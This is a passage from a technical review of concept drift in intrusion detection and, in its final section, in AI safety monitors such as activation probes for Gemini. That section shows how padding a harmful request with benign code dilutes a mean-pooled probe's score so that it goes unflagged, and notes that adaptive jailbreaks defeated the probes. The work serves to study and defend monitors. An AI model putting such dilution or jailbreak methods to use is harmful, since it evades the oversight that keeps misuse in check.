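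Analysts can label any flow, including a new kind of attack, but they are slow. Camarda, De Paola and colleagues write in *Managing Concept Drift in Online Intrusion Detection Systems with Active Learning* that real-time labelling by experts is often impractical because of the volume of traffic and the time labelling takes. Analysts can also be wrong, especially about encrypted flows, because they see little more than the classifier does unless they have logs from the computers involved.

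### Why labelled alerts don't measure recall

Analysts spend much of their time on alerts, so an operator is most likely to have labels for those. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 flows with 1,000 attacks, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, 900 of the 10,890 alerts are real. If an analyst labels 1,000 randomly chosen alerts, about 83 will be attacks, which gives the precision to within two percentage points.

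These labels help show whether a falling alert rate comes from fewer false positives or fewer detected attacks. If false positives have become slightly rarer, 900 of the alerts are still real. If either the number of attacks or the recall has halved, only 450 are real. Labelling every alert would not show which of the two had halved, because alert labels give only the product π · recall.

### Estimating recall from a random sample

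Estimating recall requires labeling flows that the classifier did not flag. The example has 989,110 of these, including 100 missed attacks, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one missed attack on average. If recall fell to 50%, the classifier would miss 500 attacks, and the sample would contain about five of them.

The actual number varies from sample to sample. If the average is m, the chance of finding exactly k missed attacks is approximately

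P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

which is the Poisson distribution. An operator could decide in advance to conclude that recall has fallen if the sample contains at least some number of attacks:

| Missed attacks needed for an alarm | False alarm, recall still 90% | Alarm, recall down to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 27% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 74% |
| 5 or more | 0.4% | 57% |

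To keep false alarms below 5%, the operator has to wait for four attacks, and would then miss a loss of nearly half of all detections about 25% of the time. The same rule would detect a smaller loss, such as a fall in recall from 90% to 80%, only 15% of the time. Detecting that fall 80% of the time would take around 90,000 labelled flows.

One sample also leaves a wide range of possible values for recall. Suppose the operator has confirmed the 900 real alerts and finds one missed attack in its sample of 10,000 unflagged flows. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of missed attacks runs from about 3 to 550, so recall could be anywhere from 62% to nearly 100%. Even if the sample contains no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident only that recall is at least 75%.

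### Sampling by score

Missed attacks often score higher than ordinary benign flows, so an operator can find more of them by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring unflagged flows. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring unflagged flows contain 80 of the 100 missed attacks. If the operator labels 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the other 939,110, the combined sample will contain about eight missed attacks, compared with about one in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged flows.

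The eight can't be scaled up as if they came from a random sample, which would give an estimate of about 800 missed attacks. Each attack has to count for the number of flows it represents:

estimated missed attacks = Σ 1/rᵢ

The sum covers the attacks found, and rᵢ is the chance that the sampling plan selects flow i. A high-scoring flow had a 1 in 10 chance, so an attack found there counts as 10, while a low-scoring flow had a chance of about 1 in 188, so one found there counts as about 188. With these weights, the estimate averages 100, the correct total.

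The standard deviation of the estimate falls from about 99 missed attacks to about 67, a smaller improvement than one might expect from the number of attacks found. Most of the remaining variation comes from the low-scoring flows, where finding one more or one fewer attack changes the estimate by 188.

How well this plan detects a fall in recall depends on the scores of the newly missed attacks. If recall drops to 50% and the extra 400 missed attacks follow the old scoring pattern, the high-scoring sample will contain about 40 attacks instead of eight, which is very hard to overlook. But if the classifier gives all 400 low scores, the high-scoring sample will still contain about eight attacks, and the low-scoring sample will contain about two, with an 11% chance of none. An operator who labelled only high-scoring flows could not detect this second kind of fall, so every unflagged flow needs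 some chance of being selected for labelling.

### What it costs to find an attack

Researchers usually count the labels an experiment uses, but an operator's workload includes every flow that somebody inspects. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues simulated this difference. If a fraction π of flows are attacks, finding one takes about 1/π random inspections, which is 100 at a prevalence of 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Inspecting alerts first reduced the number of inspections by a factor of five to eight at every prevalence they tried.

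The saving should depend mostly on the classifier. It equals precision divided by prevalence, which for rare attacks is roughly recall divided by the false-positive rate. A classifier with 90% recall would give a five- to eightfold saving if it flagged 11% to 18% of benign flows. With the 1% false-positive rate in the example above, an analyst would need to check about 12 alerts to find an attack, instead of 1,000 random flows.

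Attacks found among alerts are ones the classifier already catches, so they can't be used to estimate recall and may teach a new classifier little about the attacks the old one misses. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues therefore kept a separate random sample of 32 flows to decide whether to replace the old classifier with an updated one. At a prevalence of 5%, this check still protected against harmful updates. At 1%, it no longer did, because about two-thirds of the samples contained no attack (the expected share is 0.99³², or 72%). At 0.1%, 97% of such samples would contain none.

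Training sets can require far more labelling than these small checks. Some updates in the study used 2,000 labelled attacks. Finding that many at a prevalence of 1% would take about 200,000 random inspections, or 25,000 to 40,000 if analysts inspected alerts first. The simulation doesn't include this work because it supplies balanced training sets ready-made.

Scarce labels also weaken detectors that track errors, such as DDM and ADWIN. In another experiment, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues gave each detector eight labels from every window of 128 flows and retrained the classifier after each alarm. ADWIN rarely raised one, so on two of three datasets the classifier did no better than one that was never updated. DDM helped more, but on all three datasets retraining after its alarms improved the classifier less than retraining after alarms from a label-free detector. The comparison somewhat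 favours label-free detection, because the researchers created the drift by gradually mixing in traffic with different inputs and ran DDM and ADWIN on standard settings. On the other hand, half the flows in each window were attacks, far more than most operators would see.

### Labelling only what has changed

Han and colleagues designed a system called OWAD (Open-World Anomaly Detection) to focus labelling on the part of normal behaviour that has changed. It works with anomaly detectors and has four steps.

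OWAD starts by calibrating the detector's scores, which often bunch in a narrow range such as 0.9 to 1. It replaces each score with its approximate rank among the normal reference examples, so a calibrated score of 0.8 means about 80% of those examples score lower. Calibration keeps the scores in the same order but spreads the reference scores evenly between 0 and 1.

It then tests for a shift by sorting the old and new scores into bins and comparing the two histograms P and Q. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

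D(P‖Q) = Σ P · log(P/Q)

and a permutation test determines whether the divergence is larger than chance would produce. On network data from two different years, the test missed the shift with raw scores (p = 0.13) but detected it with calibrated ones (p below 0.01). Calibration matters here because of the bins, since raw scores that bunch together nearly all land in the same few. A KS test wouldn't need this step because it depends only on the order of the scores.

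If there is a shift, OWAD chooses which examples to label. It gives every old and new example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

mismatch + λ₁ · labelling cost + λ₂ · indecision

The mismatch is the divergence between the new histogram and one rebuilt from the weighted examples. The labelling effort rises when OWAD discards old examples, which analysts have already checked, or selects new ones. The last term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. OWAD then keeps the old examples that still represent normal behaviour and selects a small set of new ones. Analysts check the new examples and remove any anomalies before the detector trains on them.

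The update itself limits how much the detector forgets. Let θᵢ be the old value of a parameter in the neural network and θᵢ* its new value. OWAD minimises

ordinary training loss + λ₃ · Σ Ωᵢ(θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

where Ωᵢ is large if the parameter matters for old examples that are still representative. Those parameters stay close to their old values, while others can change freely. This last term seems to be a minor part of the system, as it improved F1 by only about 2%.

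### How many labels did OWAD need?

Han and colleagues tested OWAD on network traffic, supercomputer logs and login records. They judged it enough to label 10% of the new examples for the network traffic, 30% for the supercomputer logs and 5% for the login records. For the network traffic, this meant labelling 5,000 flows once a year. Many of the supercomputer log entries were identical, so analysts would have to label fewer than 1,000 for the first update. On the network traffic, OWAD's AUC was 0.09 higher than the unchanged detector's in 2011 and 0.22 higher in 2013.

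Labelling a sample of 5,000 flows a year is feasible, but it wouldn't also provide a useful estimate of recall. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of that size would contain about five attacks, and a good detector would already flag most of them. OWAD selects flows by an optimisation that isn't random and doesn't give each flow a known chance of selection, so an operator can't calculate the weights needed for an estimate.

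The researchers also tried OWAD at a large Chinese power company, on system logs from grid equipment rather than network flows. They collected tens of millions of logs from more than 20 devices over 18 weeks and reported results for three devices. The table shows the number of false positives:

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | no shift detected |
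| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The researchers traced the change on device B to a large change in the number of users and to the use of a file-transfer service. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started. Labelling and interpreting about 200 logs for one device took an operator half an hour. At that pace, labelling 10,000 flows for a recall estimate would take 25 hours, and an encrypted flow may well take longer to judge than a log entry.

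The fall from 1,678 false positives to 154 would matter to analysts, but it doesn't show that the updated detector was better at finding intrusions. Analysts labelled only the alerts, so nobody knows how many anomalies either version missed. A detector can reduce false positives just by accepting more behaviour as normal. Han and colleagues saw this on the supercomputer logs, which had true labels. An update based on Transcendent's way of choosing examples cut false positives from 2,404 to 1,508, but missed anomalies rose from 135 to 552. OWAD did better, with 1,491 false positives and 120 missed anomalies. That is encouraging for the power company, though its logs and anomalies may be very different from the supercomputer's.

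A shift test may not flag a change that matters to an operator. On Device A, false positives rose from 14 to 79, but OWAD detected no significant shift (p = 0.257).

### Choosing uncertain flows and estimating labels

Active learning lets the classifier's own uncertainty determine which flows analysts label. Camarda and colleagues describe a simple version. Their classifier, a collection of decision trees, gives each record an uncertainty score:

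uncertainty = 1 − largest class probability

After each batch, an expert labels the small percentage of records the classifier is least certain about. If the classifier's accuracy on these falls below a threshold, the system declares drift and replaces the worst-performing trees. Camarda and colleagues report that this made better use of labels than random sampling on KDD Cup 99, an old dataset of simulated military traffic.

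Accuracy on the most uncertain records can understate overall accuracy. A classifier that is right about 99% of all flows may be right about only 60% of the hardest ones, even when nothing has changed, so the threshold for detecting drift has to come from records chosen in the same way. Confident mistakes are a bigger problem. If the classifier gives a new attack a 99% chance of being benign, the attack goes to the bottom of the list and nobody labels it.

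Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) built *INSOMNIA*, an intrusion detector that updates continuously. It uses active learning to shorten the delay before each update, and reduces analysts' work by estimating labels instead of asking for all of them. They tested it by extending TESSERACT, a framework that keeps training and test data in chronological order, and concluded that accounting for drift is vital for effective detection. Han and colleagues criticise choosing flows by uncertainty, arguing that uncertain predictions don't reflect how the whole distribution has changed. That objection seems fair, since a large group of new flows can lie far from the decision boundary.

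Later systems try to do without manual labels. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments* (2025) introduces NetSight, which assigns labels to new traffic by a vote based on its distribution. *ACORN-IDS* (2026) learns from normal data and creates labels by clustering unlabelled traffic. Both can adapt when the inputs change, but if only the correct labels change, estimated labels can't reflect it, and neither can a classifier's scores. Comparing a classifier with estimated labels therefore measures whether two models agree, and both may be wrong. Training on wrong estimates can also reinforce the error with each update.

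Attackers may be able to exploit this as well. *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (2026) points out that most methods of learning from unlabelled traffic assume the traffic is benign and stable, and perform worse when it isn't. Its own method uses estimated labels only when their confidence is high, and suppresses samples that seem unreliable. This should remove many doubtful labels, but an attack that the model labels benign with high confidence would pass the filter.

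A modest number of true labels can greatly help a classifier adapt to drift. Gupta and colleagues labelled only the flows they expected to be most informative and added synthetic examples, which raised F1 on drifted intrusion data from 0.60 to 0.86. Full training on the newer CIC data had given 0.93, so selective labelling may provide most of the benefit of a complete set of labels. But the synthetic examples also contributed to the gain, and the researchers needed the fully labelled test set to measure it.

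## Does a drift alarm mean the model should be retrained?

A drift alarm means that the data have changed. Before replacing a classifier, an operator also needs to know whether the deployed model has got worse and whether the proposed replacement is better. Some shifts don't make the model worse. Sometimes the model does get worse, but no replacement would do much better. For example, even a classifier trained on the newer edition of the CIC data recognised infiltration attacks poorly. A new model can also be better when the data haven't changed, because it was trained on more examples.

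Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, whose September 2026 study is mainly about choosing between the old and new models, define the benefit of replacement over the coming windows of traffic as

benefit = Σ wₖ · (new model's accuracy in window k − old model's accuracy in window k)

where the weights wₖ add up to 1. The operator has to decide before those windows arrive, so it can only estimate the benefit.

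Switching models also costs something, for instance in testing and disruption. The cost of training the new model no longer matters at this point, because the operator has already paid it. The study's rule is to replace the old model if

estimated gain in accuracy ≥ cost of switching / (cost per error · number of flows until the next decision)

If switching models is as bad as 500 errors and the new model will classify 100,000 flows, it has to be at least 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the old one to justify the switch. An operator who fears missed attacks more than false alarms would give missed attacks more weight.

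### What predicted the benefit

The simulation uses streams of traffic built from CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. Each stream has 100 windows of 128 flows, half of them attacks. Over the first 80 windows, a second kind of traffic gradually replaces the first. After three drift alarms in a row, the simulation trains a new model on labelled current traffic.

At 250 such points, the researchers measured how much better or worse the new model did than the old one over the next five windows. Replacement tended to help more when the old model's accuracy over the previous five windows was lower (a correlation of about −0.7 in each of three settings). The drift detector's score had practically no correlation with the benefit (between −0.01 and 0.05). A more elaborate detector that took about 114 times as much computing did no better.

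The first correlation is partly arithmetic, because a model with 60% accuracy has more room to improve than one with 95%. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim to have found a cause. The second result covers only moments when the detector had already raised an alarm. Among these, a stronger alarm was no better a reason to replace the model than a weaker one, but alarms may still help to decide when to check the model.

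Monitoring accuracy directly would be more useful, but it requires labels. Five windows contain 640 flows, and the simulation had the correct label for every one.

### When the new model is worse

To test replacement without drift, the researchers kept the traffic the same and proposed new models at random times. They had trained the old model on 2,000 flows per class. The table shows the percentage-point change in balanced accuracy compared with keeping the old model throughout. The middle columns use a comparison on 32 labelled flows before each replacement.

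| Dataset | 512 per class, always replace | 512, replace unless worse | 512, replace only if better | 2,000 per class, always replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | −1.70 | −0.73 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.65 | −0.47 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| ToN-IoT | −0.24 | −0.12 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

New models trained on 512 flows per class did worse than the old one on all three datasets. With 2,000 flows per class, they did no worse on average, as expected, because without drift such a model is practically a second copy of the old one. On two of the datasets, about half of the individual replacements still lowered accuracy over the next five windows, usually by very little.

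When there was drift, replacing the model helped even when training data were scarce. In a version of the experiment that kept identical flows out of both training and testing, always replacing the model raised balanced accuracy by 6.6, 2.2 and 0.7 points with 512 flows per class, though the 0.7-point gain was not statistically clear. With 2,000 flows per class, the gains were 7.1, 3.9 and 1.1 points. The extra training data mainly reduced false alarms and hardly changed recall.

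How an operator builds the new model can matter more than the amount of data. In the study's original set-up, new models reused the old model's preprocessing, which rescales the features and compresses them into eight numbers. With this set-up, always replacing the model lowered balanced accuracy by 5.0 points on ToN-IoT with drift. When each new model fitted its own preprocessing, replacement raised balanced accuracy by 1.0 point. The 5.0-point loss is an average across 30 streams. The median stream lost 2.4 points, but seven lost more than ten.

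### What 32 labels can add

The comparison between the old and new models uses 16 attacks and 16 benign flows. One version accepts the new model unless it does worse than the old one, and a stricter version also rejects the new model if the two tie. As the table shows, the stricter version removed nearly all of the harm from small training sets.

The strict rule did well mainly because it usually kept the old model. On CICIDS2017 it replaced the model 0.23 times per stream on average, compared with 3.7 times when there was no check. If nothing has changed, keeping the old model is a very good policy, so any rule that rarely replaces it will look good. On UNSW-NB15 the strict rule lowered recall by about one point compared with always replacing the model.

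In a test on 32 flows, one more correct answer changes balanced accuracy by 3.1 points, so the test can catch a new model that has collapsed but can't reliably measure a half-point difference. When new models had 2,000 training flows per class, the comparison added no clear benefit on average, with or without drift. On UNSW-NB15 with drift, the strict version did 0.3 points worse.

The comparison therefore seems most useful when an operator can't label a large training set. Moving from 512 to 2,000 flows per class takes 2,976 more labels for each new model, while the comparison takes 32. When attacks are rare, though, the operator has to inspect many more flows than that to find 16 attacks.

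Checking first can also delay an urgent update. Retraining never lost overall in the replays that kept traffic in its original order. In one of them, a model trained on Wednesday's CICIDS2017 traffic collapsed on Friday's. Always replacing it gained 35.3 points, while the first version of the comparison gained 27.6. These replays took the comparison flows from nine windows earlier, so the flows may no longer have resembled current traffic. A third rule, which waited for statistical proof that the new model was better, kept less than a tenth of the gain on the CICIDS2017 replays. But on UNSW-NB15, where the old model still had a balanced accuracy above 80%, strict checking gained more than always replacing.

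### Deciding with ATC, DDM or ADWIN

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also compared several other policies on the streams with drift, using 2,000 training flows per class. These are the gains in balanced accuracy over never updating:

| Policy | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replace after label-free alarms | 9.44 | 4.06 | 2.50 |
| Replace unless worse on 32 labels | 9.53 | 4.05 | 2.70 |
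| Replace if ATC favours the new model | 8.80 | 3.84 | 2.60 |
| Always replace after DDM alarms | 8.66 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Always replace after ADWIN alarms | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always replace, training on half old data | 8.55 | 1.99 | 1.28 |

ATC estimates each model's accuracy from that model's own confidence, and here the operator uses the two estimates to choose between the models. It came close to always replacing. When the researchers repeated the test without shared identical flows, they could confirm this only on ToN-IoT. ATC needs no new labels when the operator chooses, but each model needs 512 labelled validation flows when it is trained. For a new model, those flows must come from current traffic, so ATC doesn't save labels compared with a check on 32 flows.

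An alarm from DDM or ADWIN triggers the training of a new model. With few labels and default settings, ADWIN hardly ever raised an alarm, so its poor results don't show how well it would work if tuned.

The streams were also unusually favourable to retraining. New models were trained on correctly labelled data with exactly the current mix of traffic. Half the flows were attacks, the drift was gradual, and old traffic never came back once it had faded out. The experiments didn't test a change in P(y|x) separately. Most of them used a support vector machine, which under drift wrongly flagged 27% to 31% of benign flows on two of the datasets, far too many for a real network.

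### On a schedule, after an alarm, or all the time

Scheduled retraining needs no drift detector, but the schedule may not match the pace of change. Retraining too often wastes labels and, with small training sets, also lowers accuracy, as the experiment with random replacements shows. Retraining too rarely leaves a stale model in place. A monthly schedule would be too slow for website fingerprinting, where accuracy can collapse within days.

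Retraining only after an alarm saves labels while traffic is stable, but it fails when the detector misses drift. ADWIN, for example, raised almost no alarms in the table. A detector that doesn't use labels would also miss a change in the labels alone, so the model would not be retrained.

Continuous updating needs little computation. In *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, Knapińska and Furdek (2026) used a small neural network to detect attacks on optical fibres. Updating it with a batch of 100 readings took about five milliseconds on a laptop. But they assume that correct labels arrive for each batch, and getting those labels is harder than running the update. Wrong labels also affect a model soonest when it is updated continuously.

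*Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Evolving Network Environments* compares the approaches on two shifts. Its system, NetSight, updates itself after detecting a shift, while AOC-IDS retrains at fixed intervals. Both estimate labels for new traffic. The systems learned from 2007 Kyoto University traffic and adapted to 2011 traffic. NetSight then had an F1 of 0.963 on the 2011 traffic, compared with 0.926 for AOC-IDS, and it still scored higher on 2013 traffic.

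The second shift was larger, from the CIC data of 2017 to a 2019 dataset of denial-of-service attacks. AOC-IDS overtook NetSight after adapting, but a version of NetSight retrained completely on old and new data outperformed both. Complete retraining also performed best on the Kyoto traffic, though the researchers consider that margin too small to justify it. The 2019 result deserves some caution because about 98% of the dataset's benign flows were synthetic.

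A light update after an alarm may be enough for a modest shift, but a new network or a very different set of attacks calls for full retraining.

### Learning from its own predictions

When labels are scarce, developers can retrain a classifier on its own most confident predictions, using them as if they were correct labels. If some are wrong, retraining raises the model's confidence in the same mistakes, which makes them more likely to pass the confidence threshold next time.

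Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-oriented Self-evolving Encrypted Traffic Application Classification for Actual Network Environment*, tried this on encrypted traffic from six Chinese media apps. They recorded the traffic between September 2023 and July 2024 and divided it into successive stages. Their classifier trained on true labels at first. It then updated itself twice, using only predictions with a confidence above 0.997. The table shows how each version did on the final stage:

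| | Original | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.595 | 0.584 | 0.590 |
| Share of flows with confidence above 0.997 | 42% | 57% | 68% |

The classifier became much more confident but no more accurate. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting and say that some of the confident predictions may be wrong.

Their figures also suggest why the model learned so little from the updates. In the first update stage, 82% of flows from QQ Music, the most common app, passed the threshold, but only 8% of flows from the video service MGTV did. QQ Music made up 77% of all traffic in that stage and 90% of the update data, so the classifier was trained mostly on an app it already recognised.

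They nevertheless argue that self-updating works, and that it extended the classifier's useful life from two months to eight. They report a 9% improvement in F1, but this seems to compare the classifier's score on all flows before an update with its score afterwards on held-out flows that had passed the confidence threshold, which are easier to classify. The updated model did have an F1 of 0.896 on the next stage, the same as the original model's score one stage earlier. But without the original model's score on that later stage, we can't tell whether the update helped.

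Malware detection has the same problem. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite a study by Kan and colleagues in which a self-updating detector got worse as it retrained on unchecked labels.

NetSight provides stronger evidence for using estimated labels. It estimates a new flow's label by measuring how similar the flow is to the average normal flow, then checking whether that similarity is more typical of the normal or the attack traffic in its training data. On the Kyoto data from 2011 to 2013, it had a higher F1 than two competing methods that used true labels for 5% of the new traffic.

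In 2014, however, every system tested performed close to chance, with a balanced accuracy of 49% to 50%. About 86% of that year's test traffic was attacks, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 0.92. Estimated labels can evidently work for years and then fail, and a system that checks itself only against its own estimates may not detect the failure.

A different solution is to get feedback from outside the classifier. *SEROA* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a mobile network that allocates capacity to each connection based on its predicted type of service. If the classifier mistakes a video stream for a background download, the stream gets too little capacity and the user has a worse experience. SEROA uses measurements of that experience to adjust the classifier's last layer.

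In tests that started from a fully trained model, SEROA's F1 improved on newer traffic not used in the updates and held steady on the old training data. Three other classifiers got worse with the same kind of feedback. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to SEROA's initial training, which makes it rely on stable parts of the traffic and ignore values that change from one connection to the next.

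This is probably the best answer to self-reinforcing errors, because a wrong prediction has a measurable consequence. But the experiment simulated six users of one base station and calculated their experience with a formula that includes the true type of service, so real measurements would be less informative. Intrusion detection also has no obvious equivalent, since a successful intruder usually tries not to disturb anyone's connection.

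### Forgetting old attacks

Correct labels don't prevent a neural network from losing old knowledge when it trains only on new data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Zha and colleagues measured it by dividing each of two CIC datasets into "old" and "new" traffic with different distributions. The table shows recall on attacks:

| | Old, 2017 data | New, 2017 data | Old, 2018 data | New, 2018 data |
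|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old traffic only | 99.98% | 40.34% | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| Then updated on new traffic | 10.37% | 98.30% | 0.01% | 99.93% |
| SSF | 99.02% | 56.96% | 99.99% | 0.00% |
| DriftXpert | 75.35% | 98.80% | 85.29% | 99.99% |

After an ordinary update, the model detected the new attacks but almost none of the old ones. SSF, which trains on a changing selection of old and new examples, retained the old attacks but learned the new ones poorly. DriftXpert did well on new attacks and kept most of its recall on old ones without storing any old traffic. It keeps the first layer fixed, averages the old and new weights, and penalises activations that move away from those of the old model. On the 2018 data, letting the first layer change reduced recall on old attacks from 85% to 0.01%.

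The split exaggerates the effect of a normal month's drift, because the researchers divided the traffic by its distribution and not by date. They also tested DriftXpert on several months of traffic from a large company, this time divided by date. Even a model trained only on the later traffic caught 84% of the earlier attacks.

Forgetting showed up more in false alarms than in recall. The model trained on the earlier traffic wrongly flagged about 3% of that period's benign flows. After DriftXpert's update, it wrongly flagged 20%, although recall on the earlier attacks stayed at 96%. An operator who looked only at recall would conclude the model had forgotten nothing. If the earlier benign traffic came back, for example at the start of a new term or season, analysts would get more than six times as many false alarms from it as before the update.

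Knapińska and Furdek tested models on laboratory data in which six kinds of attack on an optical network appeared one after another and then appeared again. A fixed model still recognised the attack it had trained on but missed the others. A continuously updated model learned each new attack, but its accuracy dropped again when an old one came back.

One proposed remedy stores old attacks. When accuracy on the latest batch falls below 90%, the system replaces some of the benign readings with stored attacks until the batch is half attacks, and then updates the model. With stored attacks, the model reached its average accuracy for each returning attack about 13.5 batches sooner than an ordinary continuously updated model. The remedy needs true labels to detect the fall in accuracy, and it didn't prevent the initial drop.

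Training on old data can also make a model worse. In the study by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, models trained on a mix that was half old data scored 0.9 to 2.1 points lower than models trained only on current traffic. The old traffic never returned in their streams, so remembering it didn't help. How much old data to keep depends on whether old attacks will return, which an operator can rarely predict. Keeping a labelled set of old attacks for testing is safer, because the operator can check whether a new model has forgotten them before putting it into service.

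### Attacks in the training data

Anomaly detectors learn what is normal from recent traffic, so they can learn to treat an attack in that traffic as normal. Suppose a detector resets its threshold each week to flag the 1% of flows with the highest reconstruction errors. If an intruder's flows make up 2% of one week's traffic and have the highest errors, the new threshold falls in the middle of them. Half of the intruder's flows then pass without an alarm, and the alarm rate doesn't reveal this because it is still 1%.

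Excluding flagged flows from the training data would help against this intruder, but it wouldn't stop one who starts just below the threshold and moves a little further each week.

A careless update can have this effect even without such planning. In Han and colleagues' test on supercomputer logs, one update quadrupled the number of missed anomalies. Their own system has analysts remove anomalies before training, but NetSight notes that clean normal data are hard to obtain.

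An attacker who knows that a system retrains itself could send strange but harmless traffic to set off a drift alarm and start an update at a moment that suits them, then send other traffic to supply misleading training examples. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues name both risks but assume in their experiments that nobody manipulates the data. Zha and colleagues also exclude drift that an attacker creates on purpose. The good results for self-updating systems in these studies therefore apply only to traffic that no attacker has manipulated.

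The 32-label comparison offers limited protection against an attacker. In an early experiment, it still prevented harmful replacements when the researchers flipped up to 40% of its labels at random, but an attacker would choose which examples to corrupt. A new model that had learned to ignore one intruder could still classify 32 ordinary flows correctly, and the operator would deploy it.

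## Do AI monitors go stale in the same way?

AI monitors can go stale for much the same reasons as traffic classifiers. New users and tasks change a monitor's inputs, as new services change a traffic classifier's. People who want to misuse a model look for prompts that the monitor misses, as attackers look for traffic that intrusion detectors miss. An update to the underlying model can also change an activation probe's inputs, much as new recording equipment seems to have changed a classifier's inputs on the Czech network in March 2022. The evidence is strongest for model updates. None of the studies below follows a monitor through months of real use, so how quickly monitors go stale is unclear.

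### New users and new tasks

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared English prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million real requests to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They measured similarity with MAUVE, a score that is near 1 when two sets of texts are alike and near 0 when they are very different. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, and prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, averaged 0.05. A change of place therefore made more difference than a few months did, as it had for the Czech and Orange networks.

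Their performance results concern language models themselves, not monitors. They fine-tuned one model on prompts from an earlier period, another user group or another place, and a second model on prompts that matched the test. GPT-4o then judged which model gave the better answer. The mismatched model lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between user groups. An answer can lose by being only slightly worse, so these figures don't measure how far accuracy fell. WildChat's answers came from several OpenAI models, so a model may sometimes have won because it learned from better examples.

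The change in prompts is the finding that matters for monitors, because many of them read the same prompts. But a monitor only has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the change might affect it much less than it affects a model that has to answer them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tests monitors directly. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes for Gemini to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They left long prompts out of the training data because including them would have cost more than ten times as much, and existing probe designs then did badly on long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over all n tokens in a prompt:

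score = (1/n) · Σ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token j. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 4 each, and ordinary tokens score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5 and the probe flags it. If the user pastes the same request into 9,950 tokens of ordinary code, the average is about −0.98 and the probe lets it through.

Probes that learn which tokens to weight most heavily had the opposite problem and raised too many false alarms on long prompts. A design that uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average did better. The failure on long prompts comes from covariate shift, since a request is just as harmful in a long prompt as in a short one. A developer can also foresee long prompts and test on them before deployment, which is harder to do with a service that doesn't exist yet.

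### Deliberate misuse

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can reword a request until the monitor misses it, just as an intruder can adjust packet sizes. The Gemini researchers tested their probes on existing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and on attacks that an automated system kept improving. Their new probe designs didn't significantly reduce the success of these adaptive attacks. This is better evidence in one respect than the intrusion datasets offer, because the attacks in those datasets couldn't adapt to the classifiers.

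Requests for offensive hacking also closely resemble requests for ordinary security work. A monitor that avoids flagging defenders has to leave many similar requests unflagged, and attackers can hide among them. Alalawi's intrusion classifiers had the same weakness with attacks that resembled benign traffic. A monitor that blocks requests also quickly shows attackers which attempts fail.

### When the underlying model changes

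An operator may update a language model and keep using the old probe. Duan tested this with two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 2 and 7 billion parameters. The probes had four tasks:

- Harmfulness probes separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.
- Privacy probes look for personal information in a text.
- Refusal probes separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe.
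- High-stakes probes separate high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones, using synthetic prompts built from templates.

Duan applied twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Duan trained three adapters, for general instructions, safety and removing personal information, and tested each one both as an add-on and merged into the model's own weights, making six updates. For the seventh, QLoRA, Duan trained a safety adapter on a quantized model.

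For each model and task, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, then froze them. Every probe scored the same held-out prompts before and after each update. Three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520 cases. A "large drop" in the table is a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
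| Quantization, standard 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA as an add-on | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Of all quantized cases, 1.9% had a large drop. Duan's explanation is that quantization is meant to preserve what the model does, so it tends to leave the model's activations nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

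The 2,520 cases come from 84 combinations of model, task and update, each repeated 30 times with different layers and training samples, so they are weaker evidence than 2,520 independent cases would be. The merged adapters are also the same ones used as add-ons, and almost exactly the same probes failed in both. The fine-tuning results therefore rest mainly on four adapters for each model. The gap between 2% and more than 40% is too wide to be due to sampling chance, but the exact rates could easily be different with other adapters. QLoRA's higher rate also isn't directly comparable with the LoRA rates, because it covers only safety training, while the LoRA rates average over three kinds of training.

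### Some probes suffered much more than others

The effect of an update depended heavily on the probe's task. This table includes the quantized cases, which make up a third of the total for each task:

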